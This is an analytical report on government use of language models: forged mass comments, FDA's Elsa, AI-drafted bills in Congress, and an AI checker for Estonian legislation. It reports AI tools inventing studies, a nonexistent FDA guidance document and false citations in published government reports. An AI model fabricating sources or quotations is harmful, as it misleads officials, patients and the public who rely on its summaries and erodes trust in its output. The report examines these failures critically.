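Forgery occurred on a far larger scale in 2017, when the Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal its net-neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. Techdirt's *Fake Comments Are Plaguing Government Agencies And Nobody Much Seems To Care* (2018) recounts how bots submitted comments under the names of dead people and used living people's identities without their permission. New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake. A campaign against the rules, funded by the broadband industry, accounted for about 8.5 million of them. It had hired marketing firms to recruit supporters, but most of those firms invented the support instead. One college student used software to submit about 7.7 million comments in favour of the rules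 under made-up names.

The commission repealed the rules in December 2017. Three of the marketing firms later paid more than $4 million to settle with the attorney general.

People can send millions of fake comments without a language model, but older campaigns relied heavily on repeated wording, which analysts could search for. A language model can give each letter its own wording and a plausible personal detail. CiviClick's website offers AI help with writing custom letters in place of repetitive form letters.

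### Objections to planning applications

In Britain, a service called Objector helps people object to developments they really do oppose. *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis of a California bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes the Guardian's account of it. The tool scans a planning application for possible grounds of objection and ranks each one as high, medium or low impact. It then writes objection letters and speeches for the planning committee, and makes videos meant to influence councillors. Hannah and Paul George, a couple in Kent, designed it after spending, by their estimate, hundreds of hours opposing the conversion of a building near their home into a mosque.

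Using the tool involves no forgery, and it gives ordinary residents some of the help that a developer gets from paid consultants. It may also find a valid objection that the council's officers missed. But it makes weak objections look professional, and a language model can fabricate a policy or a precedent. The resident spends minutes on the letter, while the planning officer may need much longer to establish that one of its grounds is worthless. If many neighbours use the service, the council has more checking to do and planning slows down.

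Requests for public records raise the same problem. The vice mayor of Vacaville, California, said AI-generated requests were slowing the city's answers to legitimate ones, the Los Angeles Times reported.

### Counting comments and reading them

The harm from machine-written comments depends on how officials use them. Suppose 500 people write to a regulator about a rule, 300 in favour and 200 against. If a campaign adds 20,000 forged letters against it, the share in favour falls from 60 percent to 1.5 percent. Officials who list the distinct arguments instead of counting letters would add only the few new ones, if any, that the forged letters contain.

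In October 2024, SoCalGas sent the South Coast board a signed letter, *Comments on Proposed Amendments to Rule 1111 and Rule 1121*, about an earlier draft of the rules. The company argued that the draft would make millions of residents replace about 10 million appliances as they wore out, and make new buildings use only electric space and water heating. Staff could check those claims against the draft and local housing data, and another 20,000 copies of the letter would not have made the claims more accurate. The board also knew who was making the argument and what the company stood to lose.

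Reading comments for their arguments therefore resists forgery better than counting them does, but it is vulnerable to volume. Staff can read one form letter and set aside its copies. If a language model has reworded all 20,000 copies, someone has to establish that they make the same point. That would take about 106 hours at 19 seconds each, the median time reviewers took to check an answer in the Department for Work and Pensions trial. The worst case is many letters that each raise a different plausible objection, especially for US federal agencies, which must answer significant objections.

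A tool like Consult could cut the 106 hours to very few. It could also make the forgery more persuasive, because it would correctly label 20,000 fake letters as expressing concern about cost, and officials would see "cost" at the top of the dashboard.

Some public bodies still need to count comments. A board deciding whether households should pay more for a water heater has good reason to care how many of them object. But the number of comments has never been a good measure of this, because people choose whether to write, and forged comments make it much less reliable.

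### Remedies and their cost to honest participants

Identity checks address impersonation most directly. South Coast has considered a secure comment portal, and the Bay Area district has indicated it may replace its email system with a website. A light check would send each named person a link to confirm the comment. This takes an honest participant a few seconds, but it proves only that somebody controls the inbox. Requiring an official identity document would stop more fakes, but it would also exclude people without one and deter tenants or employees who fear retaliation. Neither check would prevent a verified resident from submitting a machine-written letter.

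Chris Schmitz, a researcher at the Hertie School in Berlin, proposes **one statement per person**. He told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, that an obvious way to stop flooding is "to just get every citizen to say one thing". The rule needs an identity check to work, so it has the same drawbacks as that check. Unless people can revise their statements until the deadline, it would also prevent an engineer who reports one fault in the draft from reporting another a week later. It would not stop a campaign that uses 20,000 different names.

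**Duplicate detection** requires no extra work from the public. Software groups submissions with similar wording so that staff read each form letter only once. The drawback is for people who add something of their own to a campaign's template. A tenant's sentence about a faulty heater could be missed among 5,000 near-copies, although software that highlights added text would reduce this risk. Rewording by a language model also makes the grouping less reliable, which is a serious weakness in a remedy for AI-written comments.

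An agency that wants to know what the public thinks could instead survey a **random sample of citizens**. Forged letters cannot distort the result because the agency chooses whom to ask. A sample of 1,000 gives a margin of error of about three percentage points, even for a district of 17 million people. This holds only if most of those asked reply, and persuading them takes time and money. The people who know or care most will probably not be in the sample, so the agency still needs open comments to find problems it has overlooked.

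A body like South Coast would probably do best to measure opinion with a random sample and collect arguments through an open comment period that uses confirmation links and groups duplicates. This would be slower than counting emails, but far harder for one consultant to manipulate.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 1159 on 30 September 2026. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), forbids anyone from knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person contacted a government agency. It also excludes AI systems from the "persons" who have rights to comment or request records. People may still use AI for their own submissions, as long as they write about as often as an ordinary person would. That permission matters because AI can help people with disabilities take part, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection points out.

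The law has two large gaps. First, the ban covers only fakery that uses AI. If CiviClick's denial is true, the South Coast campaign would not have broken the ban even if it had forged every name, though other laws on fraud or impersonation might apply. Second, the law lets agencies use the detection tools that California requires large AI developers to provide, but the committee describes these as tools for audio, images and video, and most public comments are text. Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill in committee because they thought it raised barriers to participation without doing much about fraud. Later amendments partly answered the first objection by protecting personal use of AI, but the objection about fraud still looks sound.

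### The Administrative Conference's study

Federal agencies may get new guidance from the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that recommends improvements to agency procedure. In April 2026, the Conference began looking for consultants for a project on processing public comments, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *ACUS Update* (2026). On 26 October it asked people who have commented on federal rules to describe their experience, with replies due by 28 December.

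The study will examine how agencies receive, publish, analyse and answer comments, and which tools they use, the National Law Review reports. The conference's notice mentions "algorithmic tools" but does not name artificial intelligence. The study follows a 2018 recommendation on public participation in rulemaking and may lead to a revised list of best practices, which agencies would not have to follow. The conference also advised agencies in 2021 on managing mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments, but that was before campaigners could easily use language models to write their letters.

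## Summarising evidence: the US Food and Drug Administration's Elsa

Before the FDA approves a drug, its reviewers go through trial results, earlier filings, safety reports and the agency's own guidance. Officials say staff used to spend about half their time gathering this material, according to *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting*, the law firm Skadden's account of a 2026 conference. In June 2025 the agency gave all its employees Elsa, an assistant built on a language model, to do some of the gathering and summarising.

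### What staff use Elsa for

The FDA launched Elsa to summarise adverse events (suspected harms from a product), compare drug labels, review clinical trial plans and identify high-priority inspection targets. *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026) reports that staff also use it to draft letters and write database code.

The first version of Elsa had no access to agency files and did not connect FDA's different centres, according to a reviewer cited in NOTUS's *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’*, so staff had to supply documents themselves. With Elsa 4.0, released in May 2026, FDA began connecting Elsa to HALO, a platform that merged more than 40 of its data systems. A reviewer assessing a new surgical implant could then search earlier submissions, approvals of similar devices, trial evidence and malfunction reports together.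 The new version can also draw charts, make scanned pages searchable and search the web through a restricted channel.

Elsa probably doesn't make final decisions. Tala Fakhouri, a former FDA official who worked on AI policy, told PharmaVoice that she does not believe staff use it that way, but that the agency is still not open enough about how they use it. The FDA had said publicly that it did not use AI for enforcement or external communications, but Skadden reports that officials at the 2026 conference acknowledged using AI in connection with warning letters about drug advertising.

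### How much time it saves

The FDA Group's *FDA Launches Its AI Tool 'Elsa' Ahead of Schedule* quotes Marty Makary, then FDA's commissioner, as saying, "Tasks that previously took days can now be completed in minutes." Even if he was right about some tasks, the overall gain depends on how much faster Elsa makes gathering as a whole. If gathering takes half of a reviewer's time and Elsa makes it twice as fast, the reviewer's job gets 1.33 times faster. Even instant gathering would only make the job twice as fast. Approvals would speed up by less, because a review also includes waiting, for example while a company answers questions.

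Nobody outside the agency appears to have measured how much time Elsa saves. FDA's announcement of Elsa 4.0 contains no measured figure, and neither GAO nor the health department's inspector general seems to have published an audit. The agency and its parent department have mostly offered evidence of use. About 6,000 employees a week were using Elsa in its first month. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told Congress in April 2026 that more than 90 percent of FDA reviewers were using AI tools. These counts do not measure hours saved, although people tend not to keep using a useless tool unless their managers expect it.

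Officials did give one performance figure, 98 percent accuracy when AI blacks out confidential business information in documents that the FDA releases to the public. This figure is hard to interpret because a tool that blacks out nothing would also be 98 percent accurate on a file in which 2 percent of the passages are confidential. A company would want to know what share of its confidential passages the tool missed.

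Approval times can't show whether Elsa made reviews faster either, because too much else changed. A pilot scheme gave selected drugmakers vouchers for a decision in one to two months instead of 10 to 12, and it had led to seven approvals by the time Makary left in May 2026, according to EMARKETER's *Pharma companies prepare for FDA reset after Makary departure*. But the health department also dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 before rehiring some of them, and Fierce Biotech's *HHS bans Claude AI tool as Trump seeks full government blacklisting* notes multiple delays in drug reviews. FDA gave Elsa to everyone at once, but it could have learned much more by giving it to a random half of its reviewers first and comparing how long similar tasks took, including time spent checking its output.

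### Reports of invented studies

*FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported two days after the launch that some staff found Elsa accurate and helpful, while others said it gave wrong answers. In July 2025 CNN published more serious complaints after speaking to six current and former employees, according to Gizmodo. Three described Elsa as helpful for work such as meeting notes and summaries, and three said it made up studies or misrepresented real ones. "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable," one of them said.

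A reviewer told NOTUS about a similar problem with guidance documents, in which FDA tells companies how it interprets the rules. Elsa had quoted one that did not exist, so believably that colleagues searched the agency's network for it. The reviewer stopped using Elsa for letters to drug companies when those letters cite guidance.

These few anonymous accounts don't include an error rate, but they do show that checking the tool's output takes up staff time. The colleagues' search took time that nobody would have spent without the tool, and one employee complained to CNN that staying alert for errors also wasted time, according to Futurism.

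The FDA's position shifted over that summer. In June its chief AI officer, Jeremy Walsh, told a conference that Elsa "can't hallucinate" when staff work on documents, because the system forces it to give citations. He then clarified that this applied only to searches of document libraries, and that without them Elsa could hallucinate like any other model, according to Regulatory Focus' *FDA: If used for document libraries, Elsa cannot hallucinate* (2025). Walsh acknowledged the problem in CNN's July report, according to The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system that staff say frequently invents*. A health department spokesperson told NOTUS that language models "inherently hallucinate" and that the agency had therefore added guardrails, disclaimers and training.

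Walsh also argued that several people look at everything the FDA sends out. That helps if each of them opens the sources, but a second reader who assumes the first has done so adds very little, and automation bias makes that assumption tempting.

### How retrieval reduces fabrication

The document-library mode that Walsh described uses retrieval-augmented generation, usually shortened to retrieval. Fakhouri says FDA adopted it to reduce fabrication, with a separate library of trusted material for each centre. A typical system works like this:

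1. Software splits every document in the library into short passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. When someone asks a question, the software converts the question in the same way and finds the passages whose numbers are closest to it.
3. It gives the model the question and those passages, with an instruction to answer only from them.
4. The model writes an answer and attaches a citation to each claim.
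5. The user opens the cited passages and checks them.

Retrieval puts the reference in the model's input, so the model does not have to reconstruct it from training data. The software can also reject any citation that does not match a document in the library, which makes an invented source nearly impossible.

Walsh's claim is therefore close to true in the narrow sense that the cited document will exist. But the model can still drop a "not", report a result for one group of patients as if it applied to all of them, or cite a real document that does not support the claim. Retrieval also does not help staff who use the ordinary chat mode, and Walsh did not say how many staff used that mode.

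### Invented sources in two published reports

Two government reports from 2025 show how invented sources come to light when they get past the people who wrote and approved the text.

The first came from the Make America Healthy Again Commission, which Kennedy chairs. Its May 2025 report on chronic disease in children cited studies that did not exist. Journalists found seven of them by looking up the references and contacting the supposed authors, one of whom said she had never written the paper listed under her name. The White House blamed "formatting issues", and the government published a corrected version with different references. It did not admit to using AI. Reporters inferred it from the kind of error and from web links containing fragments of text that OpenAI's software is known to leave behind. NOTUS wrote that the references "may have been the fault of an AI tool".

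The second was a report on a computer system that helps to penalise welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The consulting firm Deloitte wrote it for Australia's employment department for about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, became suspicious when the report credited a colleague with a book he had never heard of. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October 2025 the department published a corrected version, in which Deloitte disclosed that it had used GPT-4o, the OpenAI model behind Britain's Consult. Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee, but it did not say that AI had caused the errors.

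Both governments maintained that the substance of the reports had not changed. This is more worrying than reassuring, because if officials can replace a nonexistent study with a real one without changing the sentence it supports, the sentence probably did not come from the research it cites. Rudge made much the same point about Deloitte's corrections, some of which replaced one invented reference with several real ones.

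### The study that is missing

In both cases an outsider could find the invented citations with a library search. Omitted studies are harder to detect because nothing in the summary shows that they are missing. Suppose a reviewer asks for all the evidence that a drug damages the liver, and the tool accurately summarises 19 relevant studies but misses the twentieth, which found the most serious harm. The reviewer could check every citation and statement in the summary, find no errors, and still reach the wrong conclusion.

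Retrieval makes it fairly likely that a summary will omit a relevant study. If the software has a 95 percent chance of finding each of 20 relevant studies, and the chances are independent, it finds all 20 only 36 percent of the time (0.95 to the power of 20). It can miss a study that uses unusual terms or that nobody added to the library. Questions that begin with "how many" are especially difficult because the software gives the model only the closest matches to count.

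Checking citations tests what the British evaluations call precision, and looking for missing studies tests recall. Recall is harder to test because someone has to know what the tool should have found. One way is for a reviewer to search without the tool and compare the two lists. Suppose the reviewer finds 40 relevant studies and the tool finds 36, including 32 of the reviewer's 40, or 80 percent. If the tool also found 80 percent of all relevant studies, there are 45 in total. The two lists together contain 44, so about one is missing from both. The actual number missing is probably higher, because studies that are hard for a person to find are often hard for software to find too.

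A reviewer can't do this for every question without losing the time that Elsa saves, but the agency could do it for a sample. The agency has built REN Bench, an automated framework that tests language models' answers against FDA's own data. The most useful result from it would be the share of relevant studies that Elsa misses. If the agency published that figure, outsiders would learn far more from it than from the number of weekly users.

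Even a complete summary can mislead. Steven Musser, a senior official in FDA's food programme, told the conference that AI does not judge the quality of scientific evidence. It may report that 100 papers found a substance dangerous and three did not, without considering that the three might be the better studies. Theme counts in a consultation have the same problem, but it is worse here because one large, careful trial can rightly outweigh dozens of weak ones. Skadden reports from the same discussion that answers can also vary when someone repeats a query. A reviewer who runs the same search three times and gets different lists of relevant studies at least learns not to rely on a single run to find them all.

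Some mistakes of this kind are more likely to be noticed than others. A company would notice and complain if Elsa overlooked a favourable trial, but it might have no reason to mention an overlooked sign of harm, and patients can't read the confidential parts of the application. Companies are also adapting. Skadden advises them to run their submissions through AI before filing, and Fakhouri suggests labelling data so that an AI assistant can use it. Clear labels would help everyone, but an applicant could also learn to phrase an unfavourable result so that a summary tends to leave it out. That would be a form of capture through the tool's input, though nobody has reported a case.

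### Losing the supplier

Elsa originally ran on Anthropic's Claude model in Amazon's cloud service for government data, according to Axios' *FDA launches agencywide AI tool* (2025) and NOTUS. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company's dispute with the Department of Defense over military uses of its AI. The health department then blocked its employees from Claude and told them to use other approved tools. FDA had moved Elsa to Google's Gemini by the release of Elsa 4.0, and it now runs in Google's cloud.

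The dispute was unrelated to drugs or to how well Claude summarised evidence. An agency that builds its work around one supplier's model can lose that model for reasons outside the agency's control. Lawyers writing in Clinical Leader (2026) predicted that the forced change would be faster, less methodical and less transparent than a planned one. FDA has published too little about the switch for outsiders to judge whether they were right.

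Retrieval makes changing models less disruptive. FDA keeps its documents outside the model and does not train the model on company data, so it can connect the same libraries to a new one. Testing is harder to carry over, because a different model may leave out different things from the same passages. Staff who had learned which of Claude's answers to distrust have to learn again with Gemini. An agency can prepare by keeping a set of test questions with known answers and running it on a second supplier's model before it needs to switch.

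A switch matters more as FDA gives the software more to do. In December 2025 the agency announced agents, which are AI systems that carry out several steps without a person directing each one, for tasks such as managing meetings, reviewing products before approval and validating reports. *ThinkTrends’ Agentic AI Goes Live At FDA* (Deswal, 2026) reports that another supplier's agent was processing adverse event reports at the agency by April 2026. Athni warns that an error on a shared platform can spread beyond one query through a review, and that correcting it could make reviews longer. A person who reads only the last step would have trouble seeing where the error came in.

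FDA's leadership has also changed. Makary left in May 2026, and Walsh and the acting chief information officer had left by July. In September FDA appointed Jared Seehafer to the new post of deputy commissioner for technology and AI, according to BioSpace's *Mikhail, Davis embody the FDA’s stabilization, Seehafer signals AI revolution is coming*. Keller and Heckman's *FDA Publishes Update on Use of “Super Intelligence” in Human Foods Program* (2026) reports that in November the agency announced two councils to oversee its use of AI, which an executive order now requires federal agencies to call "super intelligence". By 1 December FDA had another acting commissioner, Sara Brenner, according to Gardner's *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* (2026).

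## Writing and checking bills: the US Congress and Estonia

In October 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, passed an ordinance that stopped the city charging residents for replacing stolen water meters. Ramiro Rosário, the councillor who proposed it, revealed only after it passed that ChatGPT had written it. The ordinance was short and covered one simple matter, so the other councillors could judge it by reading it. Most bills in a national parliament are harder to judge because they insert or delete words in existing laws, and a reader has to read the bill alongside those laws to see its effect.

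In the US House of Representatives, specialist lawyers write and check bills, and some people close to them say AI-written bills are adding to their work. Estonia's parliament passed a tax law with the wrong term in it. The mistake was already in the news when somebody tried AI tools on the law, and they spotted it at once.

### The lawyers who draft for the House

The House Office of the Legislative Counsel employs non-partisan lawyers who draft bills for members. A member decides what the law should achieve, and the lawyers find the existing provisions that have to change, write the new wording and ask about anything the member has left open.

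In *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*, Burke told a House subcommittee in 2025 that his office had prepared 30,494 bills during the 118th Congress (2023 and 2024). Members introduced only 10,564, so about two-thirds of the drafts went no further. The office also prepared 21,484 amendments, 46 percent more than in 2015 and 2016. With 68 attorneys, that is roughly three bills or amendments per attorney every two working days. Many were surely short, but some were parts of very long bills. The 2025 defence bill was 1,008 pages long when it left committee, and members then filed more than 1,387 amendments to it.

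The office has hired quickly to keep up. The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* reports that the office had 47 attorneys in 2018 and 73 in April 2025, and that later testimony put the number at 78. Average experience fell 22 percent between 2018 and April 2025, from 15.5 years to 12.1, but newcomers lower an average without taking any knowledge away. The office's total experience, the number of attorneys multiplied by their average experience, rose from about 730 years to 880. The loss of senior attorneys is more serious. The number with at least 30 years' service fell from about nine to about seven while the work grew, and the experts in each area of law also have to train the newcomers in it.

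Most of this strain began before language models. Members introduced 6,536 bills in the House in 2015 and 2016 and 9,709 in 2021 and 2022, and ChatGPT appeared only near the end of the second period. Meanwhile, committee staffs are about 40 percent smaller than in 1980, and Congress's in-house expertise has shrunk by 45 percent since the mid-1970s, according to Noveck's (2025) testimony to a House panel. Staffers who have no committee expert to ask therefore have good reason to try a chatbot.

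### One thousand dollars of tax relief

Wade Ballou, who led the office from 2016 to 2024, told Politico that AI struggles to determine whether a sum of money should be a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant. All four can look like ways of giving people the same amount. Suppose a member wants to give families "$1,000 of tax relief" for childcare. One family is in the 10 percent tax bracket and owes $300 in income tax. Another is in the 37 percent bracket and owes far more than $1,000.

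| Wording in the bill | Gain for the family that owes $300 | Gain for the high-income family |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction of $1,000 from taxable income | $100 | $370 |
| Credit of $1,000 against tax owed | $300 | $1,000 |
| Refundable credit of $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

A deduction reduces the income on which a family pays tax, so it is worth more to people with higher rates. A credit reduces the tax bill itself, but an ordinary credit can't reduce it below zero. A refundable credit pays the family whatever is left over. The poorer family gets ten times as much from the refundable credit as from the deduction. An exclusion would leave certain income untaxed, such as money that an employer puts towards childcare, and would do nothing for parents whose employers don't contribute. A grant would need a budget and an agency to pay it.

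Definitions can do similar damage. Someone who works with the office told Politico that a bill defining "state" as the 50 states can exclude Washington, DC, and tribal nations from a federal programme.

An experienced drafter asks which version of a policy the member wants before writing anything. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* describes how Ward Hussey, the main drafter of tax bills for much of the postwar period, questioned committee staff about their choices and the alternatives before turning the policy into text. This practice began to change in the 1990s, when the House's tax committee started requiring legislative language before it would consider a proposal. Chatbots make it even easier to start with the text. Asked for a bill that gives $1,000 of tax relief, a chatbot may choose a deduction and write a finished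 clause, and a staffer who doesn't know how a deduction differs from other forms of relief has no reason to object.

A staffer could instead tell the model to list every undecided policy question before it drafts anything, then take the list to the member and then to the lawyers. TaxProf Blog suggests much the same, with AI as one tool for working back and forth between policy and text. This looks more promising than asking for a bill, because a list of questions is easy to check and a bad question does little harm.

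### Whether AI drafts take longer to repair than to replace

In 2026 Politico reported that congressional staff and outside groups were using Claude and ChatGPT to draft legislation. An anonymous person who has advised Congress's bill-drafting office on the technology told Politico that the office spends "more time trying to fix AI-drafted legislation" than it would need to write the bill from scratch. Politico spoke to eight current and former officials who have worked with the office, but this claim comes from that one person, and nobody appears to have timed the work. The Next Web repeats the claim as an established fact in its opening lines.

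Burke declined to comment to Politico, but he had told Congress in March 2026 that the office was "bracing for AI to expand our workload". He also said that text from outside the office, whether a person or a computer produced it, often takes significantly longer to review and revise. So at least part of the problem predates chatbots, because lobbyists and inexperienced aides were already sending in poor drafts. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told McQue in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* that 20-year-old interns write a lot of legislation and that AI might do better than some of them.

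The claim is still plausible. A lawyer who starts from an idea can ask what the member wants and write the bill once, while one who starts from a draft has to work out what each clause does, guess whether the staffer meant it, and check every reference to existing law, since a model may have invented some. Ari Hershowitz, a lawyer and technologist who has worked with the office, called wrong statutory references "a guaranteed way of introducing thousands of bugs into our legal system".

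Over the first 13 months of the current Congress, requests were only 5.7 percent higher than in the same period of the previous one, rising from 21,979 to 23,239. Politico cited a 72 percent rise, from 3,271 to 5,623, but this covers only the first 60 days. If both sets of figures count requests in the same way, requests after the first 60 days fell by about 6 percent, from 18,708 to 17,616. The early surge therefore seems to have been mostly requests arriving sooner. If AI is adding to the workload, either it is mainly making each request slower to handle, or the rise in requests came after those 13 months.

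The office could find out by recording, for a few months, the hours spent on each request and whether it arrived as an idea, a human draft or an AI draft. Staff would have to admit to using AI, which might be difficult. One staffer told Politico that it still feels taboo. In June 2026 Representative Anna Paulina Luna submitted an amendment summary that contained the words "Claude responded". She said she had not used AI to write the amendment itself.

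Staff who use the tools report saving time. One congressional aide told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that AI saves her three or four hours a week, though she won't use it for anything in her boss's name. A Republican aide said he uses Microsoft's Copilot to write amendments to spending bills. Neither account includes the time other people spend on the result. Suppose a staffer saves an hour by sending in a chatbot's draft instead of a memo, and the attorney needs two extra hours to fix it. The House loses an hour overall, but the staffer's office sees only the hour it saved. The attorney is also one of 78 specialists, whose time is much harder to replace.

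Overload may be the bigger danger, because it encourages people to skip the review. In 2025 the office introduced a "formatting only" service for clients who have their own text and don't want legal advice. This is a sensible way to save the lawyers' time for clients who do. But people who trust a chatbot too much are especially likely to choose it, and they will get back a properly formatted bill whose wording no lawyer has assessed. Monique Priestley, a member of Vermont's House who uses language models regularly, told McQue that policy staff worry in particular that lobbyists could use AI to produce professional-looking language and get it to a committee chair, bypassing the state's drafters. She knew of no case where this had happened.

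Politico reported that no bill voted on by either chamber of Congress had been found to be entirely AI-written. The best-known federal example of AI drafting is a 2023 resolution that Representative Ted Lieu had ChatGPT write, as he openly disclosed. The resolution only expressed an opinion, so poor wording would have had no legal effect.

### A tool that stops when it is unsure

The office also has a different kind of AI, the Comparative Print Suite, which shows how a bill would change existing law. In 2019 the deputy clerk of the House told a committee that the office's lawyers already had a version and had to check its accuracy themselves (Roll Call, 2019). If an amendment says "strike 'two years' and insert 'five years'", the software finds the sentence in the US Code and shows it with the change made. When it can't place the change with confidence, it returns an error. Hershowitz told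 Politico, "There's no hallucinations."

A lawyer can deal with an error message in a few minutes. A chatbot in the same position might pick the most likely section and continue, leaving the lawyer to discover any mistake. A legal drafting tool that handles 90 percent of the changes and stops at the rest can be more useful than one that handles 97 percent and gets the other 3 percent wrong without warning.

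The lawyers have had less freedom than their clients to try newer tools. Charlotte Lee, who helped design the comparison software, complained to Politico that members and interest groups could write with AI while the office couldn't use commercially available AI. By March 2026, though, a group of its staff was evaluating Copilot for tasks such as legal research, with the House's authorisation. If the office could also use a model to compare an incoming draft with the member's memo and list the differences, it might save some of the time that AI drafts add to its work.

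### The Congressional Research Service's test

The Congressional Research Service, which does research for both chambers, also writes plain summaries of bills and has a backlog of thousands. Its director, Karen Donfried, told a House committee in June 2026 that it had tested six AI models on about 1,000 bills over two years. Less than 3 percent of the results met its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026).

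This is the closest thing to a measurement that Congress has, and it looks terrible for the models, though it combines two years of tests on six models that FedScoop does not name. AI changes a lot in two years. If the tests ended around the time of the hearing, they began in about mid-2024, when GPT-4o was new. The single figure Donfried gave can hide a big difference between old and new models. If each model wrote the same number of summaries, the overall rate would be 2.5 percent even if five models failed every time and the sixth passed 15 percent of the time. The Service plans to test ChatGPT, Claude, Google's AI, Perplexity and Copilot in the 2027 financial year. Results for each model, with the version and date, would be much more useful than another total.

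The standard seems to have been very strict. In *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Wilson recalls the acting Librarian of Congress, who oversees the Service, telling a subcommittee that the Service could not accept a single hallucination or bad citation. Wilson calls this "100 percent accuracy or nothing", a threshold that no AI system can meet.

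Under a rule like that, moderate error rates lead to very low pass rates. Suppose a summary contains 20 statements, one wrong statement means failure, and errors are independent. A model that gets 84 percent of statements right would pass only 3 percent of the time, and it would need to get 99.5 percent right to pass 90 percent of the time. So the result is compatible with summaries that were mostly correct. But an 84 percent model would still average about three errors per summary, so its summaries would be unsafe to publish without checking.

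Donfried was asking for $1.6 million a year for AI staff and a better, confidential model, so a poor result from the existing models helped her case. Wilson was also asking for funding. She works for POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that trains congressional staff to use AI, and she wanted Congress to pay for a new training office and small experiments instead of a large platform. But Wilson is right that a pass rate doesn't measure how long an analyst takes to correct a failed summary, which is what matters for the backlog. If writing a summary by hand takes two hours and correcting the AI's version takes 40 minutes, the tool saves two-thirds of the time even if every summary fails.

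The Service mostly needs help with bills that never reach the floor. Many of these would otherwise have no summary, so it could reasonably accept a lower standard for them if it labelled the summaries clearly. Its caution seems right for bills that members are about to vote on.

### Estonia's untaxed casinos

The Estonian error was human. In December 2025 the Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, passed a law to cut the tax on remote gambling gradually from 6 to 4 percent, with a rate of 5.5 percent in 2026. But the text for 2026 taxed only "skill games", so games of chance, which make up most of what online casinos offer, went untaxed from 1 January.

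Tanel Tein, the member who led the bill, blamed the Finance Ministry for the wording. His account appears in ERR News' *Finance minister, Eesti 200 MP blame officials for online casino tax mixup*, along with the finance minister's reply that the mistake was parliament's own. Together with later reports, it gives this sequence:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | A comment from the ministry adds the words "skill games" |
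| November 2025 | A correction removes them |
| Second reading | The words return in the new version of the bill |
| December 2025 | Parliament passes the bill |
| 1 January 2026 | Online casinos become exempt |
| Early January 2026 | The error becomes public |
| Two days after his first criticism | Luukas Ilves publishes an AI checker for draft bills |
| 10 February 2026 | Parliament passes the repair |
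| 1 March 2026 | The tax applies again |

People found the error after enactment, without the checker. Aivar Kokk, an opposition member, alerted the public broadcaster ERR, according to SoloAzar's *Estonia Faces Revenue Loss After Tax Law Error Leaves Online Casinos Untaxed* (2026). A lawyer for a gambling company had noticed it first, according to Assodigitale's *Estonia scopre un vuoto fiscale sui casinò online*, an Italian article relaying WIRED's reporting. Ilves, a former senior government technology official, then gave the law and its amendments to Claude and Gemini. He said both immediately found the inconsistency, and he then built the checker. The order of events in ERR News' *Estonian prime minister recommends parliament use AI to check bills* rules out an early warning from AI, though Stokel-Walker writes that an AI mistake finder had flagged the issues in draft legislation.

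The repair was fast by normal standards. Parliament passed it about five weeks after the error became public, as ERR News' *Finance ministry waiting for donations from gambling companies after tax error* reports, and the Riigikogu's *Gambling Tax Act* (2009) shows the new version in force from 1 March. Nobody disputed that the tax should return, and changing the wording can't have taken long. The time went on committee discussion, readings and the wait for the law to take effect. Members also worried about a rule that normally requires six months' notice of tax changes, according to ERR News' *Online casinos can't voluntarily pay after Estonia's gambling tax mixup*. AI drafting would have saved almost none of this time, but catching the mistake in December would have avoided the delay altogether.

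The commonly cited loss of €2 million a month was a ministry forecast from the previous summer. Companies' declared income later suggested that they would have owed about €3.5 million for January and February combined. The state could not collect the tax retroactively and invited donations instead, which had reached just over €1.4 million by mid-March, according to ERR News' *Estonia's remote gambling operators have donated €1.4 million so far* (2026). That left about €2.1 million unrecovered, although the ministry expected more donations. Much of the tax goes to culture, and the prime minister said in August that the government had made up the missing funds, according to SBC News (2026). SBC News also reported that a parliamentary adviser lost her job over the error and planned to challenge the dismissal in court.

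### Whether the checker would have caught it

Ilves built the checker, called Apsakaleidja ("mistake finder"), in a few hours with AI coding software. It downloads every draft bill from parliament's website and gives the text to a language model, which looks for inconsistent terms, broken references, arithmetic errors, impossible dates, and contradictions between the bill and its explanatory memorandum. Each problem gets a risk rating.

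His first test shows that language models can find this kind of error, but the test was easy because he already knew the law contained a mistake and gave the models only that law and its amendments. An official checking bills in November would have had dozens of them without knowing which one was wrong. The published checker also had less information than Claude and Gemini. In the interview *From Slip-Up to Solution*, Ilves says that it reads only draft bills and would need the full body of existing law to make more meaningful comparisons. It might still have caught the gambling error if the memorandum said that the tax covered all remote gambling, because the bill would then have contradicted the memorandum.

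The checker's main weakness is false alarms. It rated 102 of 112 listed bills as high risk, according to Assodigitale. Ilves admits that some of its warnings are "very pedantic" and that the ratings come from a very simple instruction to the model. If five of the 112 bills had serious errors and the checker flagged all five, 97 of its 102 high-risk ratings would still be for bills without serious errors. An official can learn almost nothing from a rating given to nine bills in ten, so someone has to read the individual findings.

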